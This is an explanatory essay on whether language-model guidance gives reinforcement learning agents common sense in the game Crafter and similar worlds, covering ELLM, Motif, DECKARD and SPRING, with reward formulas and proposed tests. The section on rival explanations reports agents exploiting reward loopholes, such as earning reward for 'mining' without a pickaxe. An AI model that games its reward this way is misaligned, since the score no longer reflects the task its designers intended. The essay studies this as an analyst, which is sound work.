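# Testing whether language-model guidance gives reinforcement learning agents common sense in open worlds

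## Open-world agents and the claim made for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated house, and receives a number after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total of these numbers over time. In the early 2020s, several research groups began to add a language model, a program trained on large amounts of human text. The language model suggests what might be worth doing, and the agent learns how to do it by practice. Some of these groups report that their agents behave with common sense, which can't be checked from a game score alone.

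### Learning from reward

At each step the agent receives an observation, for instance the image on the screen. It picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward, which is a single number and very often zero. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. What training tries to raise is the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a sum over future rewards:

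G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead, and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps ahead.

Nobody tells the agent what a tree is or that lava is hot. If it learns to avoid lava, it does so because attempts in which it touched lava earned less reward than the others. Learning this way takes a lot of experience, which researchers count in steps (one per action) and group into episodes (one playthrough, ending at death or a time limit). A million steps is a low limit in this field.

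Most interesting environments are also partially observable, which means the agent can't see everything in them. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, and the right move may differ in each. A policy that looks only at the current image can't overcome this, however long it trains. Designers therefore give the agent some memory, either by feeding it the last few images together or by using a network that carries a running summary forward. This matters when judging an agent's behavior, because a thirsty agent that wanders away from a lake may be foolish, or it may just have no record that the lake is there.

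### Sparse rewards and the pull of novelty

An agent can learn only from rewards it reaches. A common way to explore is to usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. That works when rewards are frequent. When they are sparse, almost every sequence of actions earns zero, so the agent can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about fetching keys and opening doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

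One remedy is to reward the agent for progress along the way. But then somebody has to decide what counts as progress, and the rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

So researchers looked for rewards that need no knowledge of the particular game. An intrinsic reward is a training reward that does not come from the environment's own task, and the most popular kind rewards novelty. In a small environment, the agent's visits to each state can be counted, and it receives a reward of 1/√n for a state it has visited n times. Counting fails with images because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice.

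Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids the problem by using two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into an arbitrary list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers by training on the observations the agent collects. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is small for observations like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. As the agent keeps returning to a place, the reward there shrinks, so the agent can get more by going elsewhere. With this reward alone, and no access to the game's points, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

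Novelty is a weak guide because it has no connection with usefulness. The best-known example is the noisy television. Suppose an agent earns reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. A screen of random static will keep rewarding it indefinitely, so the agent may never leave. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by some of the same researchers, tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

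Random network distillation was a response to this trap. Its predictor has to match a fixed function of the current image, so it doesn't have to predict random future events. It would be unfair to treat the noisy television as a refutation of the method. But Burda and colleagues also describe odd behavior in their own agents. Once an agent had collected all the game reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and slipping in and out between laser gates. They tentatively suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. The novelty reward favors this behavior, though a person watching would call it reckless.

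### What makes a world open, and how Crafter works

The problem gets worse in open worlds, where there is far more to be curious about. "Open world" is a loose term. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts open worlds with closed, predefined tasks that have clear goals and immediate feedback. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) lists as essential worlds that a program generates afresh, sparse rewards, and a technology tree, in which the player must make simple tools before better ones. One could add that the player usually has no single assigned task.

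Minecraft is the most famous such game and researchers use it widely, but it is slow and prone to crashing. Park and colleagues also complain that when an agent fails in Minecraft, it is hard to tell whether it can't see properly, can't steer, or can't plan. Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, avoids many of these problems. Hafner (2021) built it for research and introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Most of the work on language-model advice discussed here uses Crafter or a close copy.

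A Crafter map has 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The game generates a new map for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, as it nearly can in some Atari games. But the rules stay the same. Trees give wood and lakes give water on every map, and an agent that has trained for long enough has met every kind of object in the game.

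The agent sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, centred on itself, or under 2 per cent of the map. Below that view, the image shows what the agent is carrying and its levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the agent restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes, and sleeping. If any of the three reaches zero, the agent's health starts to drain. Zombies roam the grassland. At night there are more of them, and the view becomes dim and noisy. Skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and lava kills the agent. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

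The agent can take 17 actions: moving in four directions, sleeping, doing nothing, a "do" action that acts on whatever is in front of it, and a separate action for each thing it can place or make. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking, defeating a zombie or waking up after sleep. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. The only other rewards are 0.1 for each health point regained and -0.1 for each point lost.

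Some achievements stand alone. Others form a chain, the longest of which leads from wood to diamond:

1. Collect wood from a tree.
2. Use wood to place a table.
3. Make a wood pickaxe near the table.
4. Mine stone and coal with the wood pickaxe.
5. Make a stone pickaxe, and build a furnace out of stone.
6. Mine iron with the stone pickaxe.
7. Make an iron pickaxe from wood, coal and iron, near both the table and the furnace.
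8. Mine a diamond with the iron pickaxe.

Hafner's figures for random play show that blind exploration rarely gets far along such a chain. An agent acting at random collected wood in 24.4 per cent of episodes, placed a table in 4.4 per cent, made a wood pickaxe in 0.3 per cent and collected stone in 0.0 per cent. Diamonds are hard for people too. Five experienced players, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, got one in 12 of their 100 games.

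Rewarding novelty helps a little here, but it can also make some behaviour worse. Hafner trained an agent using only the novelty reward from random network distillation, without the game's own reward. It drank water in 52.1 per cent of episodes, against 9.3 per cent for random play, and collected wood about twice as often. But it woke up safely from sleep in only 7.8 per cent of episodes, against 93.6 per cent for the random agent. Perhaps sleep offers too little novelty, though an agent that gets itself killed early could produce the same figure. Hafner used the method's default Atari settings and trained for only a million steps, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

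### The claim in its authors' words

People come to a new game already expecting that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) starts from that observation. In the paper's example, a household robot that seeks novelty could keep trying new arrangements of the furniture forever. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about ordinary life, so they might supply the missing sense of what is worth trying. The paper's method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), describes the agent's situation to a language model in words, asks for suggestions, and rewards the agent for carrying them out.

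Du and colleagues want the suggested goals to be diverse, to respect common sense and to fit the context. In their examples, chopping a tree is a better goal than drinking one, drinking water is better than walking into lava, and chopping a tree makes sense only when a tree is in view. They claim that their agents show "better coverage of common-sense behaviors during pretraining", the phase in which the agent practises without any reward from the game itself.

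*AdaRefiner* (Zhang and Lu, 2023; published 2024) makes a bolder-sounding claim for a second system, which adds a small language model that tracks how well the agent is following the large model's advice and adjusts what the large model is asked. They report that the system is especially effective at "guiding agents towards higher-level and common-sense skills", and their conclusion describes agents "exhibiting common-sense behaviors". Their example of behaviour without common sense is a suggestion to fight enemies when health is low.

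These claims differ, although they use the same phrase. Du and colleagues are talking about the range of things an agent tries. Zhang and Lu are also talking about how it behaves from moment to moment. That is closer to what most people mean by common sense, which is acting on everyday knowledge of what things are for and what is dangerous, and adjusting to the situation. An agent could do well in what it tries but badly in how it behaves, or the reverse.

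ELLM took its suggestions in Crafter from Codex, an OpenAI model released in 2021, and AdaRefiner used GPT-4, so poor advice in either study is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Researchers still use the approach, and Qi and colleagues tested a descendant of both systems in 2025. In their abstract, they claim more efficient exploration and better performance but do not mention common sense.

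### Why a high score is not enough

In Crafter, Du and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of different achievements an agent unlocked per episode. This measure is defensible because they had enlarged the set of actions to include senseless ones, such as trying to eat a zombie, so an agent that unlocks many achievements must be spending a fair amount of its effort on sensible actions.

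But Crafter's reward does little to discourage foolish behavior. An agent has at most nine health points, so dying from full health reduces its reward by 0.9, which is less than the reward for a single achievement. The agent also loses whatever reward it would have gotten in the rest of the episode, but that is very little if it has already done everything it knows how to do. An agent that drinks when its water runs low and backs away from zombies when it is hurt could unlock the same ten achievements as one that rushes through them and dies in a lava pool, and counting achievements would score the two equally.

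The difference would become visible if the environment changed, for example if lakes became scarce or a new, more dangerous monster appeared. There is some reason to expect an agent to cope if it drinks because its water is low and avoids things that hurt it, but not if it has learned a routine that happens to pass a lake, even if that routine used to score well. A claim that an agent has common sense is therefore more significant than a claim that it scores better, and it needs separate evidence.

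Sensible behavior is also not sufficient evidence that language-model guidance gave an agent common sense. Hafner trained DreamerV2, an agent with no language model that learns to predict the game and plans with its predictions, for 50 million steps on Crafter's ordinary reward. It learned to dig a shelter at night and block the entrance with stones to keep zombies out. Sometimes it planted saplings, guarded them and ate the fruit.

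## Defining common sense and its rival explanations

A claim that an agent has common sense is worth testing only if some result would count against it. Game scores can't provide such a result, but researchers still rely on them. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the language model Qwen3-8B to guide agents in Crafter and evaluates the agents by reward, success rate and an overall score.

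A guided agent is a reinforcement learning agent trained with goals, rewards, plans or hints from a language model. In testable form, the claim is that a guided agent behaves sensibly more often than an otherwise identical agent trained without the language model, even in situations its training did not cover, and that everyday knowledge in the language model's advice causes the difference. The claim is false if the two agents behave alike, if the difference disappears in unfamiliar situations, or if something other than everyday knowledge produces it, which is the hardest of these to rule out.

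### What counts as sensible

Du and colleagues set out in advance that ELLM's goals should be diverse, in keeping with common sense and suited to the context. They want diversity because an agent that practises many things is more likely to have practised something close to its later task. Their common-sense requirement excludes goals that are not feasible, such as drinking a tree, and goals that people are unlikely to want, such as walking into lava.

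These requirements apply to goals, but an agent can pursue a sensible goal foolishly, for instance by running past three zombies to reach a lake. Diversity also has little to do with common sense, since someone who does only a few things may do them all sensibly. So a working definition should drop diversity and apply the other requirements to behaviour. Under this definition, behaviour shows common sense if it follows from everyday knowledge of what things are for and what is dangerous, and adjusts to the situation.

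A single action rarely shows whether an agent meets this definition. An agent that drinks at a lake may do so because it is thirsty, or it may drink at every lake. To tell which, one has to compare what it does at the same lake when the agent's water level is high and when it is low.

The line between sensible and senseless is also less obvious than the tree example suggests. Du and colleagues counted the language model's suggestion to "mine grass" as a breach of common sense, yet their prompt gives "chop grass" as an example of a good suggestion. Everyday knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Chopping grass is useful in Crafter because it can yield a sapling, but only someone familiar with the game would know that.

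### Where everyday knowledge stops

Game knowledge means facts about one particular game that everyday knowledge does not supply. A few hard cases show where the boundary runs.

Avoiding lava counts as everyday knowledge, but it is weak evidence that language-model guidance gives an agent common sense, because an agent with no language model can learn to avoid lava by dying in it. The evidence would be stronger if the guided agent avoided lava early in training, before it had died there many times. Everyday knowledge can also be wrong about a game. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) modified Crafter to create worlds where lava may be harmless and cows may attack.

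Fighting when badly hurt is harder to classify. Zhang and Lu treat advice to do so as a failure of common sense, which generally seems right. But whether an agent with three of its nine health points is "badly hurt" depends on how hard a zombie hits and how quickly the agent can kill it. Du and colleagues increased the damage their agents did to enemies, so a fight that would be reckless in ordinary Crafter might be reasonable in their version. A fair test would check whether the agent gets more cautious as its health falls, without fixing a threshold in advance.

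Everyday knowledge is mostly enough to guess that a table needs wood, though a game could use stone instead. The number of pieces it needs is purely game knowledge, which can't be learned from experience with real tables. Du and colleagues cut that number from two to one to make training easier.

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, measured the gap between these two kinds of knowledge. Their system, DECKARD, asks Codex for the recipes of 391 Minecraft items before training begins. Codex named the right ingredients for 66 per cent of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for 55 per cent. For the 37 items in the tool-making part of the game, the figures were 81 and 69 per cent. The 66 per cent is not a measure of common sense, because Codex could hardly have got so many exact quantities right without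 training on text about Minecraft, and the same text probably supplied many of the ingredients.

Game knowledge can matter a great deal. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Crafter as a language-model agent, meaning that the language model itself chose the actions. With notes drawn from Hafner's paper on the game, it earned an average reward of 12.3 over five trials. With only a list of actions and their requirements, it earned 8.2. With no notes, it earned 0.5, less than the 2.1 they report for random play. GPT-4 therefore did very poorly with only everyday knowledge, though some of the drop may be due to its not knowing what the actions did.

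GPT-4 also never placed a stone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the paper not presenting stone-placing as beneficial, but DreamerV2 used stones for its night shelters. Wu and colleagues could assume that GPT-4 had no prior knowledge of Crafter because its training data ended before the game's release. That assumption is unsafe for 2026 models, which may well have trained on the paper, the code and years of discussion.

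### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

One way to test whether players use everyday knowledge is to change a game so that this knowledge no longer helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, where "priors" means what someone already expects before playing. They built a small browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made other versions with the same structure and shortest route, most of which changed only how things looked.

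A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. Players were told to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but not what finishing involved. They had up to 30 minutes. The table gives the averages.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
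| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised, and platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks sit among many identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

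The version with misleading appearances is the most useful here. Coins and ice cream stood in for the enemy and the spikes, while the key and the door looked like things to avoid. People took longer than they did with plain blocks, so wrong expectations slowed them more than having none. That is hard to explain unless they were acting on what the objects seemed to be. The order of play supports the same explanation. Nearly everyone in the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

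Players lost more time, however, when decoys hid which things were objects at all than when they couldn't tell what particular objects were for. This matters for guided agents because many depend on a captioner, a program or model that turns game states or events into text. A captioner that lists the objects in view has separated them from the background before the language model contributes anything.

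Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were just harder to look at by training a curiosity-driven agent on a simpler game with similar changes, since the full game was too hard for it. Hiding meanings, objects or the look of climbable and walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar, which they attribute to the design of its neural network. The averages cover only five successful runs per version, so the test could have missed a small effect, but people's times had more than doubled.

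Some of this knowledge comes from platform games rather than everyday life. Most adults online have seen such games, and spikes, keys and ladders are conventions of the genre. The experiment also measures how quickly people learn, which is only part of behaving sensibly. Priors can also lower a player's score. In another small game, 30 people assumed that reaching a princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much, so a higher score does not necessarily show more common sense.

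### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does well on new pictures that keep this arrangement, but no better than chance when the positions change.

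For a reinforcement learning agent, a shortcut is a rule that earns reward in the training setting but fails when an incidental feature of that setting changes. Testing on new Crafter maps does not solve this problem, because they come from the same generator as the training maps and share their incidental features. For example, an agent that drinks whenever it passes water, thirsty or not, will look sensible on all of them as long as lakes are common.

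Agents do learn rules like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that play the table-tennis game Pong by watching the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's position. The agents play worse if the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, though this should make the game no harder for a person.

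Blüml and colleagues favour simplified games because an agent's failure at a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. Across 17 Atari games, every type of agent they tested performed worse overall on the simplified versions. They also ran a study with 128 people to check how well humans cope with the changes.

Someone still has to decide which features are incidental. The colour of a lake is incidental to drinking, unlike water's ability to relieve thirst. If a test makes lava harmless, a sensible newcomer would still avoid it at first, so early avoidance doesn't show that the agent is using a shortcut. The test is whether the agent changes its behaviour once it has evidence that the lava is safe.

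Geirhos and colleagues recommend never attributing to a high-level ability what shortcut learning can adequately explain. This is a reasonable default, but an ingenious person can invent a shortcut to explain almost anything, so shortcut explanations should have to make predictions too.

### Five explanations of a guided agent's success

If a guided agent does better than an agent without a language model and its behaviour looks sensible, the explanation that interests most people is transferred common sense. On this account, the language model has learned from human writing that keys open doors and fire burns, its advice reflects this, and the agent acquires matching habits by training on the advice. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) argue along these lines in *Motif*. Their system has the language model Llama 2 choose between pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack, and turns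 many of these choices into an intrinsic reward.

The language model may instead have memorised the game. Codex evidently had a lot of Minecraft in its training data, and Crafter copies much of Minecraft. But Du and colleagues report that the language model in ELLM never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which most of the tool-making chain in both games depends on. Memorisation explains this omission poorly, and anything Codex had memorised about pickaxes didn't reach the agent.

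Apparent common sense may also come from hints that the experimenters supply through the prompt, the captioner or the action list. ELLM's prompt contains two worked examples with seven suggested goals in total. Those examples include six of the ten good goals for which the agent earned reward. The prompt also lists the valid verbs, and the captioner reports that the agent is hungry as soon as its food drops below the maximum.

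It is less clear how much the hints mattered. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with only two example goals, and the agent explored about as well, although the share of good suggestions fell from 64.9 to 34.1 per cent. But the new prompt also told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft and gave "Eat skeleton" as an example of what not to suggest, so it replaced some hints with others. Klissarov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which their agent did well even when the prompt gave no information about NetHack, and considerably better when it included a sentence mentioning aims such as killing monsters and collecting gold.

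Fourth, guidance might help by making the reward denser or putting practice in a better order, whether or not the advice contains any common sense. Klissarov and colleagues point out that in their method the agent is rewarded for events that tend to lead to progress, such as a door opening. The agent can then more easily work out which of its earlier actions mattered.

DECKARD's results suggest that focus alone helps a lot. It learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with Codex's recipes and 32 million without them. Without the recipes, it spent time learning to collect an average of fifteen items, most of which it didn't need. Nottingham and colleagues then damaged a correct set of recipes by adding sand as a false ingredient or deleting real requirements. Even with large errors, the agent did better with guidance than without it. So the advice needn't be accurate to help, though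 the damaged recipes still contained plenty of correct information.

But frequent reward is not enough by itself. Du and colleagues trained a comparison agent, called Novelty, that earned reward the first time in each episode that it carried out any goal it could express, including nonsense like drinking a tree. It unlocked fewer than three achievements per episode, against about six for ELLM. Their Oracle agent, which earned reward only for goals on a list of valid ones, unlocked about nine. I think a good list of goals helps, and that ELLM's language model supplied a fairly good one. These results don't show whether the model drew the list from everyday knowledge, knowledge of Minecraft or the prompt.

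Finally, the agent may be exploiting the reward, earning it in a way that defeats its purpose. ELLM counts a goal as achieved when the agent attempts the action in front of the right object, so an agent with no pickaxe can earn reward for "mining" stone without removing it. When Du and colleagues replaced their exact captioner with a learned one, chopping a tree often also earned the reward for chopping grass, because the wording was similar. Klissarov and colleagues found a case in which an agent hallucinated the character it was supposed to find. But exploitation of ELLM's reward can't fully explain its results, because the game records achievements separately.

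Several of these explanations can hold at once. Chopping a tree to get wood is everyday knowledge and a standard opening move in Minecraft, and it also appears in ELLM's prompt. A single experiment is therefore unlikely to establish one explanation over the others, and the practical aim is to estimate how much each contributes.

### What each explanation predicts

Four changes to the experiment help to separate them, provided that the experimenter makes each one carefully:

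- Remove the guidance. Train an otherwise identical agent with no language model, but keep the captioner's text and the action list.
- Shuffle the goals. Give the agent goals that the language model suggested for other situations, and keep rewards about as frequent as before.
- Rename the objects. Replace names such as "lava" with invented words wherever the language model would read them, leave the game alone, and train a new agent.
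- Change the rules. Put the trained agent in an altered-rule world, where familiar objects have changed effects, uses or locations, and let it keep learning.

The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Guidance removed | Goals shuffled | Objects renamed | Rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred common sense | Less sensible behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations | Large loss, because goals no longer fit the situation | Large loss, unless the text also describes what things are like | Early mistakes match everyday expectations, then the agent adjusts |
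| Memorised game knowledge | Slower progress on recipes, little change in everyday caution | Loss mainly where recipes need a fixed order | Large loss on recipes | Mistakes follow the original game's recipes |
| Hints from prompt, captioner or action list | Little change if the same hints reach the agent another way | Small loss if the list of good goals did the work | Little change if the hints use the new names too | Failure wherever the hints describe the old rules |
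| Denser reward or better practice order | Slower learning, which an equally frequent and well-ordered reward repairs | Little loss if frequency did the work, more if order did | Little change if reward frequency and order stay the same | No advantage over an agent trained on a matched reward without a language model |
| Reward exploitation | Less intrinsic reward, but no worse behaviour | High reward continues if the loophole accepts any goal | Little change, unless the loophole depends on similar wording | Reward collapses if the change closes the loophole |

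Renaming has already been tried in text adventure games. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) replaced all the text that an agent read and wrote with meaningless codes. Over 12 games, its average final score was 25% of the maximum, compared with 21% for the same kind of agent with readable text. The agent could memorise which codes led to reward, so an agent that receives words doesn't necessarily use their meaning. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) argues that the value of understanding language depends on what makes the game difficult, so it would be rash to conclude that words never help.

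Changing the game's rules is a better way to separate common sense from game knowledge than renaming things in the game, which cannot do this because both depend on recognising names. If building a table now requires stone, an agent relying on memorised recipes should struggle to build tables but stay just as careful around zombies.

In a related test, Wu and colleagues deleted from GPT-4's notes the fact that making a wood pickaxe requires a nearby table. Average reward fell from 12.3 to 9.4. GPT-4 failed to make the pickaxe, tried a sword instead, and eventually found the missing requirement by guessing. The lower reward shows that GPT-4 was relying on the notes, though it had some ability to adjust when they were incomplete.

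### Whether the agent itself needs common sense

Common sense might be in the agent's policy, or only in the agent and language model working together. Du and colleagues trained some ELLM agents that could see the suggested goals and others that only received the rewards. Seeing the goals brought no significant advantage during pretraining. The agents that never saw them can play without the language model, so any common sense they show must be in the policy.

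DECKARD consults Codex only before training starts. It eventually reached the same success rates with and without Codex's recipes, which suggests that the language model sped up learning but changed the final skills little. SPRING is at the other extreme, because GPT-4 chooses all its actions. An agent that keeps receiving a language model's advice during play may only be good at following instructions.

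The working definition allows for either arrangement because it concerns behaviour, not where the knowledge is stored. But researchers have to specify which system their claim is about. If they claim that an agent has learned common sense, it should still behave sensibly when they switch off the advice. If they claim only that the agent and language model behave sensibly together, they can leave the advice on, but they should also test what happens when it arrives late or is wrong.

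## How a language model's advice reaches the agent

How advice reaches an agent partly determines whether the agent keeps acting sensibly after researchers switch the advice off. A language model produces text, but a policy takes in and learns from numbers, so every guided agent needs a way to convert the text into numbers. Much of the language model's knowledge can be lost in the conversion.

One situation is useful for comparing the methods. A Crafter agent has three of its nine health points left and is short of water. It can see a lake, but a zombie stands in the way. Most people would tell it to get away from the zombie and then drink. That advice contains a goal and a warning, and it depends on the agent's condition, since a healthy agent with a sword could reasonably fight.

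### Rewarding suggested goals

ELLM, the system that Du and colleagues built, turns advice into reward. Each step of practice goes like this:

1. A captioner describes what the agent can see, what it is carrying and how it is doing.
2. The language model reads the caption and suggests goals, such as "chop tree".
3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already reached in the current episode.
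4. The agent acts.
5. A second captioner describes what the agent just did. In Crafter this is only the name of the action. Du and colleagues' version of the game has 260 actions, such as "eat cow" and "drink grass", so the name is enough to describe the attempt.
6. The program compares this description with the remaining goals and gives the agent a reward if one of them is similar enough.

The comparison uses SentenceBERT, a small language model that turns a phrase into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. If c is the description of the action and g is a goal, with embeddings E(c) and E(g), their cosine similarity is

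Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator cancels out the lengths of the lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The reward depends on the best match among the k remaining goals:

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this is above a threshold T, and r = 0 otherwise

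As an example with invented numbers, suppose the language model suggests "cut down the tree", "attack the cow" and "drink water". The agent has already drunk in this episode, so the program deletes "drink water". The agent then takes the action "chop tree", which has a similarity of 0.82 with "cut down the tree" and 0.24 with "attack the cow". If the threshold T is 0.7, the higher similarity exceeds it and the agent earns 0.82. If the agent chops the tree again on the next step, it earns nothing, because the program has deleted that goal too.

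Suppose the agent had attacked a zombie instead, and that "attack zombie" has a similarity of 0.58 with "attack the cow". The agent would get no reward with T at 0.7, but with T at 0.5 it would get 0.58 for a fight that the language model never suggested. However, a high threshold also rejects correct descriptions that happen to use different words. Du and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.5 when they tried a learned captioner, whose sentences were more varied.

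Deleting goals that the agent has reached is essential, because Du and colleagues found that agents otherwise learned to repeat a few easy goals. But under this rule, once the thirsty agent has drunk, ELLM gives it no reward for drinking again, however thirsty it gets. The caption mentions the thirst and the language model may well suggest drinking, but the program discards the suggestion. The agent still has some reason to drink, because death ends the episode and any chance of further reward, but it has to learn this by practice, as it would without a language model.

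ELLM also conveys the warning about the zombie poorly, because its reward is never negative. The language model can leave "attack zombie" off its list but can't mark it as dangerous. ELLM is therefore better suited to teaching the agent what things are for than what to fear, and even with uses, it mostly teaches the agent to do each thing once.

The caption given to the language model lists the kinds of object in view and names the one the agent is facing, but leaves out numbers and distances. One zombie two steps away and four at the edge of the view produce the same text. The word "hungry" covers every food level below the maximum, so the language model can't adjust its advice to how hungry the agent is. The lack of detail does make the method practical, because many situations share a caption and the program can reuse stored answers. Du and colleagues estimate that without stored answers,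 queries would take 27 hours in a run of five million steps.

Omissions matter more than bad suggestions. Some bad suggestions are harmless because the agent can't carry them out, but the agent can't earn reward for a goal the language model never suggests. Codex never suggested the wood pickaxe, for example.

Du and colleagues also tried yes-or-no questions in their second environment, Housekeep, a simulated house with misplaced objects. They asked a language model whether each object belonged in each possible place, and accepted the place if "yes" was more probable than "no". Across four tasks, the model rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong places but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones. Because there are few right places, each mistaken "no" removes a large part of the available reward.

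### Rewarding preferred events

Motif, by Klissarov and colleagues, has the language model judge which of two events is better rather than think of goals, on the principle that judging events is often easier than inventing goals.

The game NetHack shows a short text message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, for instance when a door opens or a monster dies. Klissarov and colleagues collected these messages from an agent that they trained on the game's score for a billion steps. They recorded the agent at regular intervals during training, so the messages cover both clumsy and competent play. They then gave pairs of messages to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each pair, the model generated a summary of NetHack, discussed the two messages, and chose the first, the second or neither.

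The next stage turns these choices into numbers. A small neural network gives each message m a score, r(m). The scores imply a probability that one message is preferable to another:

P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = exp(r(m₁)) / (exp(r(m₁)) + exp(r(m₂)))

Training adjusts the network to make the language model's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is:

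- −log P(m₁ ≻ m₂) if the language model chose the first message
- −log P(m₂ ≻ m₁) if it chose the second
- the average of these two if it chose neither

Suppose the network gives "The door opens" a score of 2 and a message about bumping into a wall a score of 0. These scores imply a probability of 0.88 that the door message is preferable. If the language model chose the door message, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If it chose the wall message, the loss is 2.13 and training moves the scores closer together. A choice of "neither" also moves them closer together, because the loss for that choice is smallest when the scores are equal.

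Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons rank events without settling which of them deserve a reward. A further formula does that:

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and the designers choose β and ε. The threshold ε removes low scores, which reduces the noise from the language model's mistakes. The count keeps the agent from fixating on one event. With β at 1, a message with a score of 2 gives a reward of 2 the first time it appears, 1 the second time and 0.67 the third. Under ELLM's rule, the second time gives no reward. The agent then trains on this reward, either alone or in a weighted sum with the game's own reward.

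Motif mainly loses information about the player's situation. The language model compares messages without information about the player's health or surroundings, and the small network also receives only the message. A message about hitting a monster therefore earns the same reward whether the agent is healthy or nearly dead. Motif can convey that fighting monsters is generally worthwhile, but not that a badly hurt player should retreat. Warnings are also hard to convey, because the threshold can set the rewards for both disastrous and dull events to zero.

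Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained only on Motif's reward survived longer than agents trained on the game's score. This may be because a dead agent stops receiving the messages that earn reward. If so, the language model's guidance provided an incentive to survive, and the agent learned how to do it through practice.

Llama 2 finishes its work before the agent starts training, so it gets no feedback on how the agent responds. It also evaluates only events from the recordings. If the agent gets further into the dungeon than the recorded one did, the small network has to score new messages by their resemblance to recorded ones.

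### Giving subgoals to the policy

A reward reduces advice to a single number. AdaRefiner instead gives the advice to the policy as an extra input. Zhang and Lu use two language models for this: a small adapter that they keep retraining and GPT-4, which they can't retrain.

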